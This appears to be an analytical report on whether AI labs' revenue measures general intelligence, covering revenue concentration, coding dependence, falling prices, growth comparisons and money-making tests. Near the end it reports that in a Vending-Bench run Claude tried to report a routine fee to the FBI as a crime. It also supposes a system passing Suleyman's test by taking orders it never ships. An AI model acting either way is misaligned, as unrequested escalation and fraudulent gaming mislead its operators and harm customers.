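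The result depends on how narrow the sectors are. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies what Claude produces in its chat product and in Cowork, an agent for office work. Conversational answers and written documents each account for about a third of conversations, and code and other technical work together account for about a sixth. If everything else is one category, the effective number is 3.6. The report also sorts the same conversations into more than 30 finer categories, the largest being explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). With those categories, the effective number is at least 8. Comparisons between companies or years therefore need a fixed list of categories.

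A system with one skill can also earn revenue from many industries. Google's advertisers include retailers, banks, airlines and drug companies. If its ad revenue came equally from 20 industries, it would score 20 even though its system did one thing. A test of general intelligence should therefore categorize revenue by the kind of work the system does, not by the customer's industry. Even then, a careless analyst might count translating contracts, manuals and film subtitles as three kinds of work.

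The measure also leaves out any ability that nobody pays for. Tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which sample tasks from many occupations, measure breadth of ability more directly.

### Dependence on a few customers

Anthropic once depended heavily on two AI programming tools for revenue. VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* reported in August 2025 that Cursor and GitHub Copilot accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in revenue. For 2025 as a whole, Reuters found that two customers, unnamed in a filing, each provided 12%.

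Its revenue has since become less concentrated. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together accounted for about 25%. Research firm Sacra's profile, *Anthropic*, puts the top five's share at 21% for the third quarter alone.

The same formula gives an effective number of customers. In 2025, two customers each accounted for 12% of revenue, so the effective number was at most 35, however small the others were. For the first nine months of 2026, it was between 20, if twenty customers paid 5% each, and 80, if the five largest paid 5% each and all the others paid tiny amounts. The lower end is unrealistic because, as Sacra reports, about 40 million smaller customers brought in 26% of revenue over the year to September.

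A company with many customers is safer financially, but its product may still be narrow. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over a year. These companies sell everything from groceries to insurance, but nearly all of them need software. If they all used Claude only for programming, Anthropic would have customers in many industries, but Claude would be doing the same kind of work for all of them.

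### Dependence on coding

The available figures on how people use Claude give different impressions of how much it depends on coding.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Code and technical work in chat and Cowork conversations, spring 2026 | About 17% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations in Claude usage, spring 2026 | About 30% |
| The same occupations in US employment | 4% |
| Coding in the February 2026 usage data | 35% |
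| Software-related occupations in Claude tasks in India | 45% |

The first three figures are from Anthropic's June report, the fourth is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, and the last is from The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). The figures cover different products and classify work differently, but they all measure use rather than revenue.

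Coding probably accounts for a larger share of Anthropic's revenue than of conversations with its models. According to Sacra, customers who pay by the token provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In Anthropic's data on work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many as the median.

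Suppose coding makes up a sixth of conversations. If each coding conversation uses three times as many tokens as a non-coding conversation, coding accounts for 38% of all tokens. If it uses 15 times as many, roughly the difference in length between an app and an explanation, coding accounts for 75%.

Programmers also use more expensive models. Anthropic's Opus models handle 54% of sessions in Claude Code but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. At late-2026 prices, a token costs twice as much on Opus 5.5 as on the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

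Chat data can also make Claude's uses appear to be diversifying when programmers have only switched products. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, fell from 24% of traffic to 19% between November 2025 and February 2026. But PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that since August 2025 the share of computer and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude.

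Office workers who don't program bring in much less revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that non-coding users of Claude Enterprise, the version for large organizations, spend less than $75 a month on average. A marketing manager in the United States earns about $80 an hour, so a customer that pays Anthropic $75 a month is buying help for the manager rather than replacing them.

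If coding brings in 60% of Anthropic's revenue and eight other kinds of work bring in 5% each, the effective number of kinds of work is 2.6. If coding brings in 40% and twelve others bring in 5% each, it is 5.3. Both revenue splits are plausible, and both give a number far above that of a single-purpose ad system but far below that of human work as a whole.

People use ChatGPT for a different mix of tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and academic colleagues, found that only 4.2% of messages concerned programming. Practical guidance made up about 29% of use, and writing and looking for information about 24% each. The effective number is between 4 and 5, depending on how the remaining 23% is divided. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, and most users pay nothing, so these shares do not show what OpenAI gets paid for. The study also covered only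 consumer accounts, so it leaves out businesses that buy OpenAI's models for programming.

### Whether one model for many uses settles the matter

Defenders of the revenue argument can reply that the concentration of sales matters little because all the sales come from a single general model. The model that fixes a bank's software can also draft a contract or explain a medical test, whereas Google's ad system can do none of these. Earning money from one kind of work doesn't show a lack of other abilities, since a lawyer who earns all her income from divorce cases can still plan a holiday.

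This reply is right that concentrated sales are weak evidence against generality, since a general system might sell first wherever customers adopt it fastest. But the reply no longer uses revenue as evidence. It relies on observations of the model doing many different things, which would be just as informative if the model earned nothing.

Defenders can also say that coding is itself broad. A programmer who writes payroll software has to understand tax rules, work out what the customer wants, plan the project and find mistakes. People also use coding products for other work. Rijo notes that NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan and write navigation commands for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Some people write blog posts with it. Anthropic found that they typically do this with a single prompt, compared with 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork. Counting all of Claude Code's revenue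 as "coding" would therefore understate the variety of work that customers buy.

But a developer can run a program and see whether it passes its tests, which makes it easier both to train a model and to catch its mistakes. Much other work is harder to check. A manager, for example, may not know for years whether a promotion was the right decision. Success at coding might therefore not carry over to such work. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks.

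If Anthropic's coding revenue levels off while its total revenue keeps doubling, the new money must come from other work, which would be much better evidence of Claude's generality than the same growth from coding alone. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note, credits Claude Code with 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies, but warns that if this market stops growing, Anthropic's revenue will narrow before it diversifies. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is already close to saturation, after Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed in the third quarter.

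### How much a few professions could pay

Some argue that missing skills would limit an AI company's revenue. The usual reply is that a few professions could support trillions in sales, even if AI did no manual work or original research. Whether they could depends on the price of AI compared with the wages it replaces.

One participant in the May 2026 debate estimated that AI is worth about six times what customers pay for it. The participant valued all knowledge work at $35 trillion a year, so AI that replaced all of it would bring in only about $6 trillion a year in revenue. The participant thought even $1 trillion to $3 trillion in revenue, with strong growth, would be fairly strong evidence of AGI.

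The table applies the same reasoning to smaller groups of workers. Its figure for programmers is $1.5 trillion a year, which assumes 30 million professionals worldwide who cost an average of $50,000 a year. Its figures are $10 trillion for engineering, medical and legal expertise and $30 trillion for all knowledge work.

| Price of AI compared with wages | Programming | Engineering, medicine and law | All knowledge work |
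|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $1.5 trillion | $10 trillion | $30 trillion |
| Half | $750 billion | $5 trillion | $15 trillion |
| A sixth | $250 billion | $1.7 trillion | $5 trillion |
| A tenth | $150 billion | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |

If AI companies earned a tenth of what programmers are paid, programming alone could bring in about $150 billion a year. That is roughly the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, with both counted gross. The two companies could therefore have earned that much without AI that could replace people in any other occupation, although customers were also buying other kinds of work.

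A few professions could also support $1 trillion, since AI companies would earn that much by doing all the work in engineering, medicine and law for a tenth of current wages. The case is much weaker for $10 trillion. To earn that from these three fields, the companies would have to replace every worker and charge as much as the workers had earned, which competition would make difficult. Even if AI replaced all knowledge workers, companies would have to charge at least a third of those workers' wages to reach $10 trillion. Lower prices could increase demand, since people who can't afford a lawyer would buy legal advice at a tenth of the price, but demand would have to grow tenfold to make up for that price cut.

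The professions in this example also require many abilities. Engineers, doctors and lawyers all have to question people, notice what is missing from their answers, weigh conflicting evidence and remember a case for months. A system that could do everything in these jobs except the physical work would probably match people across most cognitive tasks, and so count as AGI in the ordinary sense. But it would fail Nilsson's employment test because it couldn't wash dishes or repair a roof. Despite earning trillions of dollars a year, it would also fail Larsen's definition if it were poor at research, because that definition depends on how much AI contributes to AI research.

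## Separating capability from price, competition and adoption

What AI companies could earn from programmers or doctors depends on what they charge as well as on what their models can do. A company's revenue is the price of what it sells multiplied by the quantity it sells:

revenue = price × quantity

Most business customers pay per token, so the revenue from them depends on the price per token and the number of tokens they use. The newsletter aiproem reports in *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* that Chinese AI labs and their investors think about revenue in these terms, looking for the best balance between charging more per token and selling more tokens.

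When prices fall, use of AI models can grow faster than spending on them. Vercel, a company that gives web developers access to Claude, provides an example. Its data for July showed token use rising by 59% and spending by 37%, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The average price per token must therefore have fallen by about 14%, so the spending figure alone would have understated the growth in use.

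A better model can raise both price and quantity, but so can many other things.

### What else moves price and quantity

Competition can lower prices. Gordon (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that by the summer of 2026, Chinese models were competitive with American ones on capability and much cheaper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks that summer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. A company that cuts its prices by 30% and sells the same amount loses 30% of its revenue, even though its model is as good as before.

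Subsidies also lower prices and attract customers who would not pay the full cost. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argues that AI use is still partly subsidized. Anthropic's accounts suggest that subsidies do not explain much of its growth. Tom's Hardware calculates that, after paying to serve its customers, Anthropic kept 12 cents of every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. A growing subsidy would have pushed that figure down. Some subscribers on flat monthly plans may still use more than they pay for.

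Computing power limits the quantity a company can sell. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available computing power. A company in that position can charge more for a better model, but it can't sell more tokens until it gets more chips or makes its models more efficient. New chips can also raise its revenue even if the model doesn't improve.

Companies can also find new ways to sell the model they already have. OpenAI began selling advertising in ChatGPT in 2026, and the ad business had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue by early December, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Advertisers pay that money mostly to reach people who use the model for free.

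Governments can stop sales entirely. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, paused subscription renewals and refunded recent subscribers. Its Italian subscription revenue stopped while it continued to sell access to the same model in France.

Demand can also jump for reasons unrelated to the product. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025), revenue at Cheniere Energy, which exports American natural gas, rose from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022 because gas prices soared.

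### When the price of an ability falls thirteenfold

The price of AI has fallen so quickly that the drop can hide large increases in use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the "price of thought", the lowest cost at which any model could reach a given score on a test. Across five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, this price fell by about 47% every quarter. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents a year later.

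One of the tests is GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. In early 2025, an OpenAI o3 model answered 75% of them correctly for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

Suppose a company sells one fixed ability, such as summarizing a court judgment. Over a year, the price falls to a thirteenth of its starting level, and customers use the service ten times as much.

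| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Price per summary | $1.30 | $0.10 |
| Summaries sold | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Revenue | $130 million | $100 million |

Revenue falls by 23%, although customers get ten times as much work from the AI. To keep revenue from falling, the company would have to sell thirteen times as many summaries as before.

The price elasticity of demand measures how much more customers buy when a price falls. At an elasticity of 1, use grows just enough to keep revenue level. In the example, the elasticity is about 0.9, so revenue falls. Using records of how businesses and developers used AI models, Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the short-run elasticity was slightly above 1. If that held for such a large price cut, revenue would rise a little, but much less than use.

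One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the price of completing real work probably falls much more slowly than the price of achieving a given test score, because customers also pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results. If a lawyer spends $20 worth of time checking each summary, the total cost falls only from $21.30 to $20.10, about 6%, and few customers would use the service ten times as much for a saving that small.

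AI companies avoid most of this loss of revenue by selling better models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price per token of the cheapest class of models halved about every 13 months, while the price of the best models showed no clear downward trend. One reason is that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models.

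Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and half as fast two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else offers. High revenue may therefore depend more on a model's lead over its rivals than on its capability, and competition could make AGI cheap if every company had it.

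### Epoch AI's analysis of growth in 2026

The combined revenue of the two largest AI labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, grew faster in 2026 than before, even though prices fell. You and Bye add the two companies' run rates together so that sales one company wins from the other cancel out.

| Period | Combined run rate at the start | At the end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
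| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

The run rate rose 3.5-fold in about eight months. You and Bye call this acceleration "simply astonishing", but add that growth may have slowed within the year. The combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, then took about four months to double again.

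The amount of AI work customers bought probably grew more than revenue did. If the price of a fixed ability falls thirteenfold per year, it drops to less than a fifth of its starting level in eight months. If prices fell that fast for everything the two labs sold, customers would have bought about 19 times as much AI work in August as in January. The true figure is probably lower because many customers pay for the newest models, whose prices fall less.

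You and Bye distinguish two sources of growth, progress and diffusion. Progress brings in revenue when a new model can do something that earlier ones could not, for example when an accounting firm starts paying for AI because the latest model can reconcile its clients' books. Diffusion brings in revenue when existing abilities reach more users and uses, for example when a second firm buys the same model a year later. Diffusion slows after a few years, once most potential customers have bought the product, but progress can keep adding revenue as long as models improve.

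Sales of a new technology often follow an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and then leveling off. If each big improvement in AI starts a new S-curve, total sales are the sum of those curves. The table shows a made-up company that sells a chatbot and later adds a coding agent.

| Year | Chatbot | Coding agent | Total revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | – | $1 billion | – |
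| 2 | $5 billion | – | $5 billion | 5-fold |
| 3 | $9 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | 2-fold |
| 4 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | 3-fold |
| 5 | $10 billion | $70 billion | $80 billion | 2.7-fold |
| 6 | $10 billion | $90 billion | $100 billion | 1.25-fold |

Growth speeds up in year 4 because the second curve begins to climb, and almost stops in year 6 because no third curve has started. In year 5, nobody could tell from total revenue alone that growth was about to slow sharply. Each new curve has to be much larger than the last to sustain the same growth rate.

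OpenAI's revenue has followed one such curve. The company earned about $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye think that coding agents may have started another curve when they became good enough for everyday use, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. AI might start more curves by completing large projects or automating white-collar work outside programming.

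If revenue keeps growing this fast, You and Bye argue, each further year is evidence that AI is on its way to transforming the whole economy. If growth slows for good, AI will look more like earlier industries that matured. But continued growth could also come from a series of fairly narrow products, and a chip shortage could slow growth while models were still improving. Labs also spend revenue on computing for better models, so a strong link between revenue and capability would not show that capability caused the revenue.

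Test scores do not account for the acceleration in revenue. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Over roughly the same time, the growth rate of the two labs' revenue more than doubled. Adoption may have sped up, or coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness, since a small improvement can matter a lot if it makes a product reliable enough to buy.

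Customer data don't settle the question either. About 45% of the 85,000 businesses tracked by Ramp, a payments company, pay for Anthropic's services, according to Understanding AI. That share has barely grown since July 2026, and OpenAI's has been level since mid-2025. But for every $100 that Anthropic's existing customers spent a year earlier, they spent about $900 by September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If Anthropic's total revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, as it did between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, these customers accounted for nearly two-thirds of its revenue by September 2026.

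Most of the growth therefore came from customers that already had Claude, which could reflect diffusion, greater capability or both. A bank that spends nine times as much may have given Claude to nine times as many employees, or it may have started using Claude for work that earlier models could not do. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to know what the bank's employees did with Claude.

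Slower revenue growth is just as ambiguous a sign of capability. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, according to Understanding AI. In the third quarter it grew by less than 50%, to about $17 billion. Zvi mentions several possible reasons, including customers' dislike of some recent Claude models, the strength of GPT-6 Astra, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model, and a seasonal dip in use. Only the first two relate to what the models can do, and the second is about a rival's model.

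### Zoom, Moderna and other sudden booms

The COVID-19 pandemic caused Zoom and Moderna to grow as fast as the AI labs. The figures are from the two companies' annual reports. Zoom's financial years end in January, so its first figure is for the year just before the pandemic. Moderna's first figure is for 2020.

| Company | First year | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | $0.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.5 billion |
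| Moderna | $0.8 billion | $18.5 billion | $19.3 billion | $6.8 billion | $3.2 billion |

Zoom's revenue more than quadrupled in a year, about as fast as the two AI labs' combined run rate grew in 2025. The growth came from offices and schools closing, since Zoom's software could already host video calls in 2019. Most businesses that needed video calls soon had them, so growth almost stopped. Revenue did not fall, because those businesses kept using them.

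Moderna had a new product, a COVID-19 vaccine, but its revenue later fell by more than 80% in two years because fewer people wanted vaccinations, even though the company could still make them. Gilead Sciences had a similar boom when it introduced a new hepatitis C drug. Epoch AI notes that Gilead's revenue rose from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014, then leveled off and declined.

A single year of fourfold growth is therefore weak evidence of a lasting increase in capability. The AI labs' growth differs from these booms because no outside emergency set it off and it has continued since 2023. Epoch AI found no company that had gone from about $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within three years. The fastest it found was TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which took five years, while the fastest American companies, Tesla and Meta, took seven. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9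 billion to $81 billion in about ten months, although it has yet to book that much revenue over a full year. Such growth makes a one-time surge in demand a less likely explanation, but it is still compatible with both wider adoption and progress in capability.

### Open-weight models that earn little

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download and run the models. Several Chinese companies release strong models this way and earn very little compared with OpenAI and Anthropic.

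Fortune (2026) reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) had revenue of about $105 million in 2025, and MiniMax had $79 million. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.6 billion, 44 times Zhipu's. According to You and Bye, every company that mainly develops models, except OpenAI and Anthropic, had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026.

A gap in capability explains only part of the 44-fold difference in revenue between Anthropic and Zhipu. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, so a company six months behind it in both models and sales would have earned about a third as much. Delay alone would explain the difference only if Zhipu were about 20 months behind.

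Much of the rest comes from how these companies release their models. A developer who can download a model for free doesn't need to pay its maker, and any cloud company can offer the same model, which pushes the price toward the cost of running it. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* finds that the companies that provide the computing capture most of the revenue. Alibaba's cloud service, for example, charges customers by the token for models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and others. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 product on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and programmers who buy Composer 2 pay Cursor.

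Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading labs less than people think, because the labs' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Lower prices may protect the labs' market share, but they don't make revenue a better measure of capability, since customers pay less for the same ability whichever they use.

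A company that published the weights of an AGI might have almost no revenue while other companies earned large sums by running copies of it. An open-weight developer's low revenue is therefore almost no evidence about how capable its models are.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished. The November figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. GPT-6 had brought a surge in sales. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2, between those two dates, and the report's sources blamed much of the shortfall on the new model's lackluster debut.

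GPT-6.2 was a very capable model by other measures. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) summarizes a November test of six models on Epoch's own work tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If other customers had the same experience, they had little reason to spend more on a model with higher test scores.

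Competition may also have mattered. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal chart of spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. OpenAI's share of what businesses spent there on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenAI's models did not get worse that autumn, so the fall must reflect Anthropic's offerings, its prices, or changes in who was buying.

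Falling prices could explain why OpenAI's revenue stayed flat, even if its models were doing much more work. The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both cut the prices of some models. If the price of a given level of ability falls by 47% a quarter, it falls by about 35% in two months, and customers would have to use about 50% more to keep revenue flat.

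Large companies also often take more than two months to approve new software, so some of GPT-6.2's effect on sales may not have shown up by the end of November. The episode shows that a higher-scoring model doesn't reliably bring in more money soon after release, and a researcher should expect the same of a model that qualified as AGI.

### Models and computing that labs keep for themselves

A model generates no revenue until customers can pay to use it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. GPT-4 was far more capable than anything OpenAI was selling in 2022, but it contributed nothing to that year's $28 million in revenue. If a lab built AGI and used it only for its own research, the lab's revenue would not reflect it at first. Revenue might rise later if the AGI helped to develop other models that the lab sold.

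Labs also use most of their computing for purposes other than sales. The table gives Tom's Hardware's estimates of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.4 billion | At most 27% |
| Free access to Claude | Up to $0.6 billion | Up to 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.9 billion | At least 66% |

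If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its total computing from research to customers and earned the same return as on its existing sales, its revenue for the half-year would have been about $6 billion (38%) higher. This is probably an overestimate, because customers still waiting for capacity may have been willing to pay less. But since demand exceeded supply, Anthropic could have sold considerably more access to the same models by doing less research.

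The share of its computing that Anthropic used to serve customers fell from 44% in the first half of 2025 to 27% a year later. Comparing its revenue with a lab that does little research would therefore understate Anthropic's capability, and the understatement could grow if labs give more of their computing to AI systems that do research.

### How to isolate the effect of capability

A researcher could compare sales just before and just after a company releases a better model at the same price. Anthropic's releases suit this comparison because the company charged developers the same $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The researcher would need daily sales for each model, the number of tokens per task and the sales of a similar product that did not change. If sales rose by 40% after the release and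 sales of the unchanged product rose by 15% over the same weeks, the new model would account for an increase of about 22% (1.40 / 1.15 ≈ 1.22).

The unchanged product is hard to choose because if customers leave it for the new model, its sales fall and the estimate comes out too high. A lab could avoid this by giving the new model to a randomly chosen half of its customers for a few weeks and comparing the two halves.

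Public cases of this kind are suggestive but not well controlled. Moonshot reportedly earned more in February 2026, after launching Kimi K2.5, than in all of 2025 (Trivium China, *Chinese AI labs see fast growth, still far behind US*, 2026). A jump that large is hard to explain without the release, but registrations on MiniMax's platform also quadrupled, so demand for Chinese coding models may have been rising in general. OpenAI's two autumn releases make a better comparison, because its brand and sales staff hardly changed between them. Sales surged after GPT-6 and stayed flat after GPT-6.2, which suggests that customers respond to some improvements but not others.

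In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin used data from the marketplace OpenRouter to track how many tokens developers used with each model after its release. Use of new models rose quickly and settled within weeks. Some releases mainly drew use away from other models, while others mainly brought in new use. The data cover only one marketplace, whose users are quicker to try new models than most companies, so the results are weak evidence of how long a bank would take to adopt one.

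Tracking customers who switch models would show how the same buyer judges two models at the same time. This requires each customer's spending and token use with every supplier, along with prices and contract terms. Payment companies like Ramp can see the spending, and marketplaces like OpenRouter can see the tokens and prices. Fradkin found that many apps on OpenRouter use several models at once, so a researcher would have to study how customers divide their spending as well as complete switches. The researcher should also exclude customers who left for other reasons, such as Anthropic's rules on keeping data from Fable.

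Switching between models shows only which one better suits a customer's purposes. Customers might move back and forth over small differences in price or speed whether both models were AGI or neither was.

Outages provide a different kind of evidence, because they remove a model suddenly while its price, its reputation and the customer's other tools stay the same. If a company's programmers finish 30% less work on days when Claude is down, Claude probably accounts for about that much of their normal output. Researchers need exact outage times, which AI companies post on public status pages, and hourly work records for people who do and don't use the model.

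Economists have studied ChatGPT's effects by looking at periods when people lost access to it. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors were relying on it to make decisions. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT. In 2023 they compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered as people found ways around it. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers, they found that less experienced programmers in Italy temporarily produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less routine work.

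The conflicting results show that such estimates depend heavily on the sample and the measure of output. Short outages also understate a model's value, because people can put off a task for an afternoon or switch to another chatbot. A month-long outage of every major model would be far more informative, but companies that depend on AI would try hard to prevent one.

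## Tests that give an AI system money or paid work

A researcher can measure what AI systems earn by giving several of them the same starting money, tools and customers, deciding in advance how much people may help, and running each system many times. If one system earns three times as much as another, the difference comes either from the systems or from chance, and the repeated runs show how much chance matters. Company accounts can't separate these causes. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026, for example, come from a single period in one market, and thousands of employees and several cloud companies contributed to them.

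Revenue is hard to interpret because it can be difficult to attribute to the AI system, can come from a narrow skill, and depends on market conditions. The tests that come closest to removing these problems do so by leaving out paying customers. They attach a price to a task, have someone grade the result, and count the price as earned if the work is good enough.

### Suleyman's $1 million and Fridman's $1 billion

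Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The system would have to design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising. People would approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the documents. Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, thought a system might manage this in as little as two years. In his view, passing would show "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between the chatbots of 2023 and AGI, rather than AGI itself.

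Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) objected that most people would fail the test, while a simple script that invested in mutual funds would pass if it had enough time. The script would not pass in the few months Suleyman allowed, since a tenfold gain takes 34 years at a return of 7% a year. But the objection about people is a good one, because if most people would fail, a system's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

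"Make $1 million" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to sales or profit. A system could reach $1 million in sales without making any profit by spending $100,000 on goods, selling them at cost and doing this ten times. To make $1 million in profit, it would have to turn the $100,000 into $1.1 million.

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a looser test from March 2026. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, when an AI could start a technology company and build it into one worth more than $1 billion. Fridman suggested five to twenty years. Huang answered that it could do so now and that "we've achieved AGI". He added that Fridman had said a billion but "didn't say forever".

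Keegan, in *Jensen Huang*, quotes Huang's example of a small app made by Claude that a few billion people might each pay 50 cents to use before it went out of business. The app would need two billion paying users, about a quarter of the world's population, to reach $1 billion in sales. Huang said only that this was "not out of the question", and named no company that had done it. In the same interview he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. He therefore thought AI systems could reach the threshold even though he did not expect them to match the people who build and run a large company.

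Both tests leave important conditions open.

| | Suleyman's test | Fridman's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | $1 million, in sales or profit | A company worth over $1 billion |
| How long success must last | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human help | Approvals, bank account, signatures | Not stated |
| Number of attempts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Legality | Not stated | Not stated |

A system could pass Suleyman's test by taking $1 million in orders for goods that it never shipped. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder Wants the ‘New Turing Test’* raised a milder objection, that a product might sell without being good or helping anyone. Fridman's threshold is also weak because it depends on what investors will pay, and a company that attracts enough attention can reach a high valuation without much of a business.

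### Luck and repeated attempts

Suppose 1,000 agents with no special skill take Suleyman's test, and each has a 1% chance of a tenfold gain by luck, for example because a product it picked at random became fashionable. About ten will pass, and the chance that none will is less than 1 in 20,000. The ten winners would hold $10 million between them, so if the other agents lost everything, the group would have lost 90% of the $100 million that the testers handed out.

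How much a pass proves depends on how the testers chose which result to report. The table uses an assumed pass rate of 50% for a skilled agent.

| What the testers report | Probability if skilled | Probability if only lucky | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, chosen in advance, passes | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |
| The same agent passes twice in a row | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 2,500 |
| At least one of 1,000 agents passes | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 1 |

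A news story about an AI that made a fortune usually belongs in the last row, because nobody writes about the agents that failed.

The calculation also assumes that the agents succeed or fail independently, but copies of one model may not. If most of them pick the same product, one change in fashion decides nearly all of the results, and testers may learn little more from 1,000 runs in one month than from one run. Testers therefore need to spread the runs over different months and markets.

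Gambling makes luck a much bigger problem. An agent that stakes all its money on one fair bet that would multiply it by ten has a 10% chance of winning, so about 100 of the 1,000 agents would pass. Suleyman's requirement to sell goods rules this out, but a test that only counts the final balance would allow it.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench in February 2025. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But the model's results varied widely between runs. In one failed run, it treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing fee to the FBI as a crime.

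The startup replaced this test with a harder version in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent now runs the business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with about $5,500. By late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182, according to TechFeed.

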